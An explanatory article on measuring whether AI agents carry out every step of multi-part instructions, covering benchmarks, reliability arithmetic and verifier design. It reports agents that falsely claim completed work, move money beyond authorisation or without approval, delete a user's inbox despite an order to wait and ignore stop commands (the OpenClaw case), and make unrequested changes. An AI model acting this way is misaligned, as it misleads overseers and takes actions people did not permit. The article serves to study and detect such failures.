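# Do AI models follow every part of an instruction? Measuring, comparing and preventing dropped steps

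## What a multi-part instruction is, and how parts of it get dropped

A multi-part instruction is a request that contains several separate things to do or avoid. People often give such instructions to language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Someone who asks for a product description may also set its length, list three facts to include and rule out a word. A company may tell a model to process an invoice, which can take a dozen actions in four pieces of software. Models usually carry out most of such an instruction, but sometimes they leave out one part and present the work as finished, and the person who gave the instruction has no easy way to notice.

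A requirement is a single thing that an instruction asks for or forbids and that can be checked separately. Many research papers call this a "constraint." It is the unit for measuring how fully a model follows an instruction.

### Many requirements in one reply

The simpler case is a multi-part prompt, a single request with several requirements that the model answers in one reply. A checker needs only the text of that reply. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) describe asking GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, for advice that met eight requirements. The model met four of them by answering in valid JSON (a strict data format that other software can read), staying within 50 words, mentioning a year and using the word "therefore". It missed the other four, which were to add a line beginning "Summary:", keep the title to ten words, include a section headed "Assumptions"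 and write in lower case throughout. No error message appeared. The example is a little unfair to the model, because the paper lists JSON plus a formatted heading among the pairs of requirements that no reply can satisfy, and that conflict is a fault in the instruction.

Standardized measurement began with prompts of this kind. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, introduced IFEval, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) of 541 prompts. Each prompt has one to three requirements from a list of 25 types that a short program can check, such as a minimum word count, a keyword that must appear a set number of times, or a ban on commas. GPT-4 met every requirement in 76.9% of the prompts, and 83.6% of the requirements counted individually. PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, scored 43.1% and 55.8%. In *Eureka* (2024),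 a comparison of nine models, the strongest met every requirement in 80 to 82% of prompts. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, pointed out that even models with 2 billion parameters, small for the field, were scoring above 80%. They suspected that models had learned the 25 types and not the general skill, so they wrote 58 new types. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on those. IFEval's prompts were also shorter and had fewer requirements than instructions in real use. AgentIF, a later collection of 707 instructions from 50 working applications, averages 11.9 requirements and 1,723 words per instruction, according to *SEIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow instructions.

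### Many steps, taken by an agent

AgentIF's instructions come from agents. An agent is a model that works in a loop. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, gives it the instruction and a list of tools. The model answers with a tool call, which is a short structured message that names an action (such as reading a file or sending an email) and fills in the details. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a final message instead of another tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit on time or steps.

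Between one turn of the loop and the next, the model itself retains nothing. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting false completion reports, expresses a single turn as

$$(r_t, a_t) = \mathrm{LLM}(C_t),$$

where the context $C_t$ consists of the user's instruction plus everything the agent has reasoned, done and observed so far, and the model turns it into a piece of reasoning $r_t$ and an action $a_t$. The context is the agent's working memory, and it has a maximum size. A requirement from the first line of the instruction has to compete there with every file and email the agent has opened since.

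A trace is the full record of a run, including its messages, tool calls and results. Anthropic, which makes Claude, distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

A workflow is a job done in several steps, some of which depend on earlier ones. The requirements for a single reply mostly don't depend on each other, so if a reply misses its word limit, the rest of it may still be usable. In a workflow, one missing step can make the others worthless or dangerous. *Work Agents* (2026) notes, for example, that a correct forecast cannot take effect while a required approval is missing. A reader can check a reply by reading it, but checking a workflow means looking at what the agent did to other systems and in what order.

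### An agent sets up a supplier

Suppose a purchasing department gives an agent access to email, a telephone service, the supplier database and a case log, and tells it to set up a new supplier as follows:

1. Check the supplier's tax form.
2. Search the database for duplicates.
3. Get approval from finance if the order is above $5,000.
4. Create the supplier's record.
5. Enter the bank details.
6. Phone the supplier to confirm those details.
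7. Email the person who requested the supplier.
8. Log the case.

The order is for $8,000, so step 3 applies. Step 6 exists because fraudsters send companies forged forms with their own account numbers, and a phone call to the real supplier can expose the forgery. The agent completes steps 1 to 5, skips the call, emails the requester, logs the case and reports that the supplier is set up and ready for payment.

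The run completes seven of its eight steps without crashing, and 87.5% looks like a good score. The record is in the database, the requester has an email and the log has an entry. A test that inspected only the supplier's record would pass this run. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, argue that scores based on outcomes alone hide failures like this one, and that critical applications need an evaluation of the process too. Some test designers already check the process. In CXBench, a set of customer-service tasks described in *Work Agents*, a run counts as a "false pass" if it reaches the right final state without obtaining a required consent.

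### Which failures are dropped steps

Most people would describe the supplier run as a failure to follow instructions. They would use the same words for several other things that can go wrong in the same job. A dropped step, in the sense that matters for measurement, is a required step that the model could have taken and did not, whether or not it says so. Applied to the supplier job, that definition sorts the failures like this:

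| Failure | In the supplier job | Dropped step? |
|---|---|---|
| Omitting a step | The agent does everything except the phone call | Yes |
| Stopping early | The agent creates the record and ends the run | Yes, four of them (steps 5 to 8) |
| Doing steps out of order | The agent creates the record, then asks finance for approval | No; it took the step but broke the rule on order |
| Ignoring the result of a check | The search finds the same supplier, and the agent creates a second record anyway | No; it ran the check but acted against it |
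| Refusing openly | The agent writes that it will not phone outside parties | Yes, a disclosed one |
| Lacking the skill | The agent phones, but misreads the account number and confirms the wrong one | No; it tried and got it wrong |
| Reporting work not done | The agent writes that the supplier confirmed the details by phone | No; this is a fault in the report, usually on top of a dropped step |

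Safety specialists make similar distinctions for people. *Human reliability analysis of bronchoscope-assisted percutaneous dilatational tracheostomy*, a study of a hospital procedure that opens the patient's windpipe, uses a standard list of human errors called SHERPA. The list separates omitted, incomplete and mistimed actions, and separates checks in the same way. For agents, *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) uses a similar definition of omission to the one above. An omission is a turn on which someone asks the agent for a step, the step is available, and no valid execution follows. This definition is somewhat broader because it includes attempts with a wrong work-order number.

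Plain omission and early stopping differ mainly in how many steps go missing. A run counts as early stopping only if the model ended it, because a model that the harness cut off at a time limit had no chance to continue. Dropped steps are common even among recent models. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested one model each from OpenAI (GPT-6.1 Sol), Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5), Google (Gemini 4 Argon) and xAI (Grok 4.7) on simulated banking jobs. In 800 attempts at tasks with a single instruction, the models reached an acceptable main decision 574 times, but in 173 of those attempts (30%) they failed the part of the score that covers the required actions. Some of the 173 failures probably involved actions that a model took but got wrong, so 173 is an upper limit on how many of the 574 attempts had dropped steps.

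Doing a step in the wrong order can have the same effect as dropping it. An agent that requests approval after making a payment has done the step late, and one that never requests it has dropped the step, but either way nobody in finance could object before the money moved. On nine of the multi-turn tasks, Rupawalla examined 255 attempts in which the model executed a financial action, and in 31 of them it had no prior approval. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), some health assistants also acted before the simulated patient had confirmed anything, and got replies like "Wait, did you actually send that?" It still makes sense to score order separately, because an agent that phones the supplier too late already has the step in its plan and so needs a different remedy.

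Ignoring the result of a check is a stranger failure, because the agent already has the information. In one of the banking runs, Gemini read that a revised approval request was still pending, then transferred $51,800 though it was authorized to send only $43,650. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in agents working under long company handbooks. The result of a check can also trigger a new requirement. If the supplier instructions had said "if you find a duplicate, stop and ask the requester", an agent that found one and carried on would have dropped that step as well.

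It may seem harsh to count an open refusal as a dropped step, but it meets the definition: the step was required, the model could have taken it, and it remains undone. Because the person in charge knows about an open refusal and can decide what to do about it, a tester should record disclosed and undisclosed drops separately. Stopping is also sometimes correct. If finance rejects the supplier, steps 4 to 6 are no longer required, so an agent that stops there and tells the requester why has not dropped them.

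The hardest words in the definition to apply are "could have taken". Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, stress that the same symptom can have different causes: a tool call may fail because the agent invented an argument, because the outside service was down, or because the agent did not validate a malformed response. If a supplier never got a call, any of these could be the reason, or the agent may never have tried. The trace usually shows which it was, but testers have to design their tests to establish whether the agent was able to do the step. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, did this for five file-review jobs. They made sure that all the files fitted into each model's working memory, so that lack of room could not explain an unopened file. They also planted defects in the files and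 confirmed that a model could find each one when given only the relevant files. In one of the banking tasks, by contrast, Grok obtained the missing instructions in all eight attempts but got the calculation wrong every time. That looks like a lack of skill, which a checklist would not obviously help.

An agent's report may not match what it did. *MCAIR* compares the two using yes-or-no values: $\phi_{\text{exec}}$ is 1 if the trace supports the claim that the agent completed the task, and $\phi_{\text{report}}$ is 1 if the final report claims or strongly implies completion. The report is false when $\phi_{\text{exec}} < \phi_{\text{report}}$, as in the supplier case, where the values are 0 and 1. Smyth and colleagues use finer categories that also cover reports that don't mention skipped work. Across 1,140 runs with twelve models, agents left at least one file unopened in 774. They admitted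 this in 152 of those runs, didn't mention it in 213, and explicitly claimed a complete review in 409.

False claims of success are less common in other settings. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service runs and found that the agent claimed success in 616 and acknowledged the problem or handed over to a human in 753, while 361 were unclear. It is also uncertain whether stronger models report more honestly. In *PatientAgentBench*, the weaker agents accounted for most of the invented tool calls, while the stronger ones tended to skip confirmations. Smyth and colleagues compared models of different strength within the Claude and GPT families and found that the more capable ones were about as likely as the others to present an incomplete review as complete. The two results may be compatible, since inventing a tool call is a cruder falsehood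 than calling a partial review a full one.

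## What one dropped step costs, and how reliable a workflow must be

When a chat reply leaves something out, the person who asked for it may notice the gap when reading it. An agent's work takes effect without anyone reading it first. In the supplier job, the bank details go live as soon as the agent enters them, and the next program to use them may be the one that pays invoices. Later steps also depend on the missing one. The accounts team will assume that somebody phoned the supplier, because the procedure requires it, and will make each payment on that assumption. Some consequences are also permanent. A clerk can correct an account number in a minute, but the company may never recover money that a fraudster has withdrawn.

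An omission can also matter when it does no harm at the time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has already volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so nothing goes wrong, but anyone who guessed a reference could get in the same way. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026), a benchmark for in-car assistants, includes a similar run. A driver asks for the sunroof to be half open, and the agent opens the sunshade and the sunroof but skips the weather check its rules require. The car ends up as the driver wanted, but the run fails because CAR-bench also scores whether the agent made the required checks.

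### The OpenClaw inbox

The best-known case of a harmful omission occurred in February 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people connect to their email and other accounts, began deleting messages from Summer Yue's inbox without waiting for the required approval. Yue was a safety specialist and a director of alignment at Meta. Ahmed (2026) reports in the Fortune column *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue first tried the agent on a small "toy" set of emails, then released it on the whole inbox.

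According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, Yue asked the agent to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue sent several stop orders from a phone, but they had no effect, so Yue ran to the computer to kill the program. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports the loss of hundreds of emails.

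According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the agent's earlier history to make room, and the instruction to wait was lost in the process. That is plausible, but it rests on Yue's own reading of the run. Windows Central reports that Yue had also tried to delete every "be proactive" instruction from the agent's settings beforehand, and wasn't sure of having found them all. Whatever the cause, weeks of successful use on the toy inbox had not revealed the problem.

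The agent failed only one requirement. It carried on with its main job, sorting old mail, but skipped the step that would have let Yue stop it in time.

### From one step to a whole job

If an agent carries out each step with probability $p$, and success on one step has no bearing on the next, then it completes all $n$ steps with probability

$$P = p^n.$$

An agent that is 99% reliable on each step completes all eight steps of the supplier job 92% of the time, so about one supplier in 13 has at least one step missing. With 30 steps, the agent would complete the whole job 74% of the time.

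| Reliability per step | 8 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 92% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.0% | 90.5% |
| 99.97% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 97.0% |

Solving the formula for $p$ gives the reliability each step needs. For a target $P$ close to 1, the allowed failure rate per step is roughly $(1-P)/n$. If a 30-step job must succeed 99% of the time, each step can fail at most about 0.03% of the time, so $p$ must be at least about 0.9997.

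Toby Ord applied the same idea to time instead of steps in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The essay builds on *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which the evaluation group METR measured agents' "time horizons". An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. Ord suggested that agents run a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work, so the time horizon behaves like a radioactive half-life. On this model, an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its time horizon, and 99% of the time on tasks about one sixty-ninth as long. An agent with a ten-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person under nine minutes.

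METR's own figures show a somewhat larger drop at 80% success, with horizons four to six times shorter than at 50%. METR had too few tasks to measure the 95% horizon with confidence, so the 99% figure is an extrapolation.

### Where independence fails

The formula $p^n$ is a good first estimate, but its assumption is false in at least three ways.

Agents can sometimes recover from a failed step, for example by repeating a search of the supplier database that timed out. When Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made tools fail with a probability of 20%, most models did nearly as well as they had without the failures. This ability to recover helps less with dropped steps. A failed tool returns an error message, which prompts the agent to retry, but an agent that skips a phone call gets no such message.

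Steps also get harder in longer tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open-weight reasoning models the same task at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate on the shared ones. Much of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt. A value of $p$ measured on short tests is therefore likely to be too high for a long workflow, which makes $p^n$ too high as well. The task was synthetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to office work, though the direction probably does.

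The third problem is that failures cluster in hard tasks. If every attempt had the same, independent 84% chance of success, an agent would succeed three times in a row 59% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 84% on CAR-bench's ordinary tasks, but it succeeded in all three runs on 80% of them. It succeeded at least once on only 93%, when independent attempts would have given over 99%. It could nearly always do most of the tasks and nearly never do a few. METR's data have the same pattern. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, against about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

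Clustering also makes it hard to tell how risk changes during a task. Zhao proves that the published curves cannot establish Ord's 2026 conclusion that the risk of failure per minute falls as a task goes on, which would help long workflows. Suppose each task has a constant risk, but some tasks are riskier than others. Nearly all the successes among long tasks then come from the safer ones, so the combined curve flattens as if the risk were falling. Even a rising risk within each task could produce the same curve.

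### Succeeding every time

Because of this clustering, an average pass rate is a poor guide to whether an agent will do the same job properly every time. The measure for that is pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds at the same task in all of $k$ separate runs. If $p_t$ is the success rate on task $t$ and there are $T$ tasks, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}.$$

The order of operations matters, because the formula raises each task's rate to the power $k$ before averaging. Raising the average itself to the power $k$ gives a lower number unless every task is equally hard. These three imaginary agents all have an average pass rate of 90%:

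| Success rates across tasks | Average | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

The last agent is by far the easiest to manage, because a company can find the jobs it always fails and give them to someone else. That wouldn't work for the first agent, which could fail on any job.

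A tester has to estimate $p_t$. If a model succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the usual unbiased estimate of $p_t^{\,k}$ is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of all groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. With seven successes in eight runs, the estimated pass^2 for that task is 21/28, or 75%. When $n = k$, the estimate is 1 if every run succeeded and 0 otherwise. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on making agents more consistent, measures inconsistency as the difference between pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k.

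CAR-bench uses both. It has 254 tasks of three kinds: ordinary requests, requests that are impossible because a tool or some information is missing, and ambiguous requests. Averaged over the three kinds, the scores fell noticeably when a model had to succeed three times:

| Model | One run | All three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 68% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 54% |

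GPT-5.2 leads CAR-bench by one point on single runs but ranks last of these three models on consistency. The one-point lead is too small to mean much, while the five-point gap in consistency would matter to anyone choosing a model for unattended work. The widest gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was GPT-5's on ambiguous requests, where it did the first on 68% of tasks and the second on only 36%.

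These models date from early 2026 or before. A newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, had a similar gap even with software that checked its actions against the rules before they took effect. In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), it solved 80.0% of a hidden set of 30 tasks at least once in three runs, and 53.3% in all three. Compared with a baseline, the checking software added 13.3 points (four tasks) to the "at least once" score but only 3.3 points (one task) to the "all three" score. The paper attributes this to the checks removing mistakes from individual drafts while the model still wrote a different draft each time.

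Requiring consistent success also shortens the tasks that an agent can handle. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's calculation, based on METR's data, of the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. That length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary time horizon. It would have been four times shorter if the risk of failure had been constant and the same for every task, so clustering reduces the penalty here too.

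### How many clean runs are enough

An agent that sets up 20 suppliers in a test without dropping a step may still be unreliable. An agent that failed on 10% of suppliers would have about a 12% chance of passing that test.

The general calculation is short. If the true failure rate is $q$, the chance of $N$ clean runs in a row is $(1-q)^N$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $q$ gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence, which for large $N$ is approximately

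$$q_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 clean runs, and to show that it is below 0.1%, about 3,000. If one run fails, the 1% target takes about 475 runs. The exact formula is better for small numbers of runs, and by that formula five clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

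The rule assumes that the test runs resemble the real jobs and are independent. Three hundred runs on a single supplier mostly measure how the agent handles that supplier. Because failures cluster in particular tasks, running 300 different suppliers once each gives a better estimate of the overall failure rate, while repeating the runs for each supplier shows more about consistency. Yue's toy inbox didn't meet the first assumption. It was too small to fill the agent's working memory, so no number of clean runs on it could have tested what the agent would do when that happened.

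Few published tests come near these numbers, so small differences between models deserve little trust. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested four models on a question-answering benchmark and found that scores based on one run per question ranked the models in a different order 29.3% of the time.

### Princeton's study of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University made the broadest attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used only the 26 airline tasks that earlier reviewers had found free of errors. Each model attempted each task five times. The team also rephrased the instructions in five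 ways, made tools fail, and changed details such as date formats.

From these runs they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics cover | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same actions in the same order, and cost about the same | Still low; agents chose similar actions but varied their order |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives tool failures, format changes and rephrased instructions | High for failures and formats, uneven for rephrasing |
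| Predictability | Whether a model's stated confidence matches its results and separates successes from failures | Confidence matches average results better than before, but on GAIA it is no better at singling out failures |
| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how badly | Fewer violations in recent models; wrong charges and refunds the most common |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The team leaves safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. Their main claim is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

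Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the changes between the preprint and the final version, which was published at the ICML conference in 2026. The final version adds newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It also corrects a serious mistake in the metric for consistent outcomes, which gave zero to any task with mixed results. The metric is now $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of successful runs on a task, so four successes out of five score 0.36. The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers, for instance from a file stored next to the question or from online copies of the benchmark, and blocked that access. The general trend remained after these changes, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

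The claim is probably right about consistency, but the overall reliability score makes the lag look larger than it is. Accuracy can rise from near 0 to 100%, while parts of the reliability score are already high when accuracy is low. The least accurate agent on the Princeton dashboard gets 16.7% of tasks right but scores 0.92 for robustness, because robustness compares an agent with its own normal performance. It also scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, because failing a task every time counts as consistent, so this score can't be expected to rise in step with accuracy. The four agents with the highest overall reliability score 0.81 to 0.87 on the same metric, with about 75 to 80% accuracy.

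The study also doesn't count dropped steps directly. Its closest metric is rule compliance, which on τ-bench includes whether the agent verified the customer's identity. The trend in compliance is encouraging, and the same four agents committed no violations in 94 to 99% of tasks. However, GPT-4o judged compliance and may have missed some violations. The study also used only one harness per benchmark, and all 15 models are older than those in Rupawalla's banking tests.

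Two models with the same imperfect accuracy can be very different to work with, as the three imaginary agents above were. One objection to measuring reliability separately is that it will follow from accuracy, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, but reply that no current model is close to it on realistic work.

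### When the agent reports the gap, and when it doesn't

The cost of a dropped step depends heavily on whether anyone knows about it. Let $q$ be the chance that the agent drops the step and $r$ the share of drops that it reports. Let $F$ be the cost of having a person do the step late, $h$ the chance that the missing step would have caught a problem, and $L$ the loss if nobody catches it. The expected cost per job is then

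$$E = q\,\bigl[\,rF + (1-r)\,hL\,\bigr].$$

The phone call to the supplier can serve as an example, with invented figures. The agent drops the call for 1% of suppliers, and a clerk can make a missed call for $10. One new supplier in 500 is a fraud that the call would expose, and each fraud costs $50,000 before anyone notices. Over 1,000 suppliers, the agent drops ten calls. If it reports all ten, they cost $100 in clerks' time. If it reports none, the expected loss is $1,000. In the file-review runs by Smyth and colleagues, agents admitted about a fifth of their incomplete reviews, and at that rate the expected cost would be $820. An agent that dropped twice as many calls but reported them all would cost $200.

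The company also has to search all 1,000 jobs to find the ten bad ones, because the model doesn't report the steps it dropped. If checking each job takes $2 of a person's time, the search costs $2,000, which is more than the expected loss it prevents. A short program that compares the call log with the list of new suppliers would cost almost nothing per job, so whether checking saves money depends on whether software can do it.

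The averages in this example are also misleading. With ten silent omissions per 1,000 suppliers, a fraud gets through only once in 50,000 suppliers on average, so a company could go years without a loss and conclude that the calls were unnecessary. And $h$ may rise above one in 500, since fraudsters who get through once will try again.

### Jobs that can tolerate an omission

Plenty of work doesn't need this level of care. If an agent drafts a report and forgets one of six charts, the author can add it. Rabanser and colleagues argue that moderate reliability can be enough where a person reviews the output before it takes effect, as with most coding assistants. But they argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be unacceptable when its output is the final action. They also concede that consistency can be undesirable, for example in a brainstorming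 tool.

The objection is correct about many jobs, but it assumes the reviewer will notice what is missing. A reviewer can see that a report lacks a chart, but an open sunroof looks the same whether or not the model checked the weather before opening it. Human review works well for catching omissions that show in the finished work, but poorly for catching skipped checks and approvals, unless the reviewer also sees the record of the run.

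The acceptable failure rate also varies between steps of the same job. In the supplier workflow, if the agent failed to email the requester one time in fifty, the result would be a few messages asking what had happened. The phone call needs a stricter target. If the company will accept an expected loss of $50 per 1,000 suppliers from silently missed calls, then with the figures above it can allow one such omission in 2,000 jobs, or 99.95% reliability on that step. Showing this by testing alone would take about 6,000 runs without a missed call. Similarly, aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion flight hours without such a failure to demonstrate.

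A single percentage for the whole job doesn't show these differences, and neither does a near-miss score, which allows one failed requirement, whichever it is. Of the few parts in Yue's instruction to OpenClaw, the wait for approval was the only one the agent could not safely drop. If it had overlooked half the inbox or made poor suggestions about what to delete, Yue would have lost a little time.

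## Turning an instruction into checks and scores

To find out whether an agent did everything it was told, a tester first has to write down what "everything" includes. The work goes in this order:

1. Split the instruction into single requirements.
2. Mark each one as required, forbidden, conditional or dependent on order.
3. Decide which ones are binding.
4. Choose how to check each one.
5. Choose how to add up the results.

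It is best to settle all of this before looking at any runs, because a tester who sees the results first may relax a requirement that a favoured model keeps failing.

### From eight steps to ten requirements

A check that combines two conditions has no clear answer when only one of them holds. For example, step 6 of the supplier job is to phone the supplier to confirm the bank details, but an agent could phone and talk only about delivery dates. The call and the confirmation therefore need separate checks. Long prompts can produce long lists of checks. Surge AI's *ComplexConstraints* has 1,559 criteria for 75 realistic prompts, or about 21 per prompt.

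Some instructions are too vague to check. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, started from existing checklists for agents' work and removed about 6% of the items as ambiguous or unverifiable. For example, a demand for the "most up-to-date" information is ambiguous without a date or a source. Requirements in the same instruction also have to be compatible. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, listed the conflicts among 15 types of requirement, such as all upper case and all lower case, and combined only requirements that a single reply could satisfy together.

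The supplier job yields ten requirements:

| | Requirement | Kind | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens the tax form | Required | Verifier on the tool calls |
| 2 | It searches for duplicates before creating the record | Required, order-dependent | Verifier on the tool calls |
| 3 | Finance approves before the record exists | Conditional (orders above $5,000), order-dependent | Verifier on the approval and its time |
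| 4 | The database has a record for the supplier | Required | Verifier on the database |
| 5 | The record has the bank details from the form | Required | Verifier on the database |
| 6 | The agent reaches the supplier by phone | Required | Verifier on the phone log |
| 7 | The supplier confirms the account number | Required | LLM judge or person, from the transcript |
| 8 | The requester gets an email about the new supplier | Required | Verifier for the recipient, LLM judge for the content |
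| 9 | The case log has an entry | Required | Verifier on the log |
| 10 | Nothing else changes | Forbidden outcome | Comparison of records before and after |

If the order is only $3,000, requirement 3 does not apply, and the tester should leave it out of that run's total instead of counting it as a pass. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) does this by giving each of its 555 business tasks a list of only the checks that apply to it.

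The person who owns the procedure should decide which requirements are binding, since this takes judgment. The steps are numbered, but most of their order doesn't matter. For example, an agent can log the case before it emails the requester. The search and the approval do have to come before the agent creates the record, since either can be a reason not to create it. The agent also has to make the phone call before anyone pays the supplier, but the call protects the company equally well whether it comes before or after the agent enters the bank details. The tone of the email is only a preference, so it shouldn't decide whether a run passes.

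### A check written in code

Most of the checks in the table are verifiers, small programs that each check one requirement. A verifier for requirement 6 could look like this:

```
function supplier_was_phoned(run, answer_key):
    for each call in run.phone_log:
        if call.number == answer_key.supplier_phone
           and call.answered
           and call.time is after run.start:
            return PASS
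    return FAIL
```

The program reads the phone service's log, so an agent cannot pass just by reporting that it phoned. It takes the supplier's number from the tester's answer key, because a forged tax form may carry the forger's number, and a call to that number would confirm the forged account. The instruction doesn't tell the agent where to get the number, so a tester who wants to include forged forms should first ask the purchasing department to add a rule that says where. Otherwise the test will penalize agents for breaking a rule they were never given. The simulated supplier should also answer the phone, because if it doesn't, a missing conversation isn't the agent's fault.

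Verifiers need testing too. It helps to run each one on a job known to be correct and on a copy with the step it checks removed. Panavas and colleagues revised checks that a correct reading of the company handbook could not satisfy or that an obviously wrong solution could pass.

Sometimes code can compute the entire correct answer in advance. *PACIFIC* (Dreyfuss, Abu Nassar and colleagues, 2025) describes a test generator built at IBM that works this way. Each test gives a model a starting number or word and a chain of instructions, each applied to the previous result. One instruction asks for the next perfect square, which turns 4 into 9, and another shifts every letter back by one, which turns IBM into HAL. Code runs the same chain and checks the model's results against its own. This grading takes almost no computation and gives the same result every time, but it depends on the model writing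 its answers in the expected format. Most of the errors by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, came from breaking that format, although it ranked first of the six models tested.

### Things the agent must not do

An agent can do everything on the list and still fail the task by doing something extra, such as creating a second record or paying the first invoice. Checks for required outcomes usually miss this because they test whether something exists, and they pass whether it exists once or twice. In one run that Banerjee and colleagues describe, an agent charged a customer $15.50 twice. Its reply was fine, and it took all the required actions in the right order. Only the check on the final state failed, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

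Counting records before and after a run catches many unwanted actions that a tester did not foresee. In one task from the benchmark by Panavas and colleagues, an agent must schedule three exit interviews in a calendar that already has 283 events. The final calendar must have exactly 286 events, and the mailbox must still have its original seven messages. Checks for forbidden outcomes make up 28% of the benchmark's 824 criteria.

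Counts miss edits, as well as deletions matched by an equal number of additions, because the total stays the same. The exit-interview task therefore also checks that the departing employees' details have not changed. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents' files before and after each run to find unrequested additions, edits and deletions. When the job was only to run or test an existing function, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 left unrequested files behind in 79% of runs. This method produces false alarms, because running a program can create temporary files or alter others as a side effect. The team filtered out the temporary files and inspected some of the other changes by hand.

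Checks for forbidden outcomes are just as incomplete on their own, because an agent that does nothing passes all of them. On CRM-Agent-Bench tasks with explicit prohibitions, agents avoided the forbidden outcomes in 91.2% of runs but passed every check in only 66.8%. The benchmark counts a required action only if the tool call succeeded, but it counts a forbidden action against the agent even if the software refused it. That seems right, since the software might not refuse it next time.

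### Verifiers, LLM judges and human graders

No simple program can decide whether the supplier really confirmed the account number in a conversation. Testers often check such requirements with an LLM judge, a language model that reads another model's work and decides whether it meets a requirement. Otherwise, a person has to check them.

| | Verifier | LLM judge | Human grader |
|---|---|---|---|
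| What it can check | Counts, exact values, times, records, tool calls | Meaning, tone, whether a text covers a point | Meaning, plus unclear cases that need knowledge of the business |
| Cost | Time to write, then almost nothing per run | At least one model call per run | Minutes per requirement |
| Typical errors | Fails good work in an unexpected format | Accepts partial work, invents extra conditions, changes its verdict | Misses details in long records, disagrees with other graders |

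Human grading is slow. Peng and colleagues needed about 500 hours of skilled work to label 2,458 individual requirements, or 12 minutes each, including getting a second opinion and settling disagreements. At that rate, grading ten requirements in each of the 300 supplier runs needed for a 1% target would take 600 hours.

When code can check a requirement, a verifier is almost always a better choice than a model judge. Harada and colleagues used both to grade replies on requirements such as length limits and banned words. With five requirements per prompt, 57.4% of replies met all of them according to the verifiers, and 81.5% according to GPT-4o as judge. With more requirements, the figures fell to 21.3% and 65.7%, so the judge's scores missed most of the decline.

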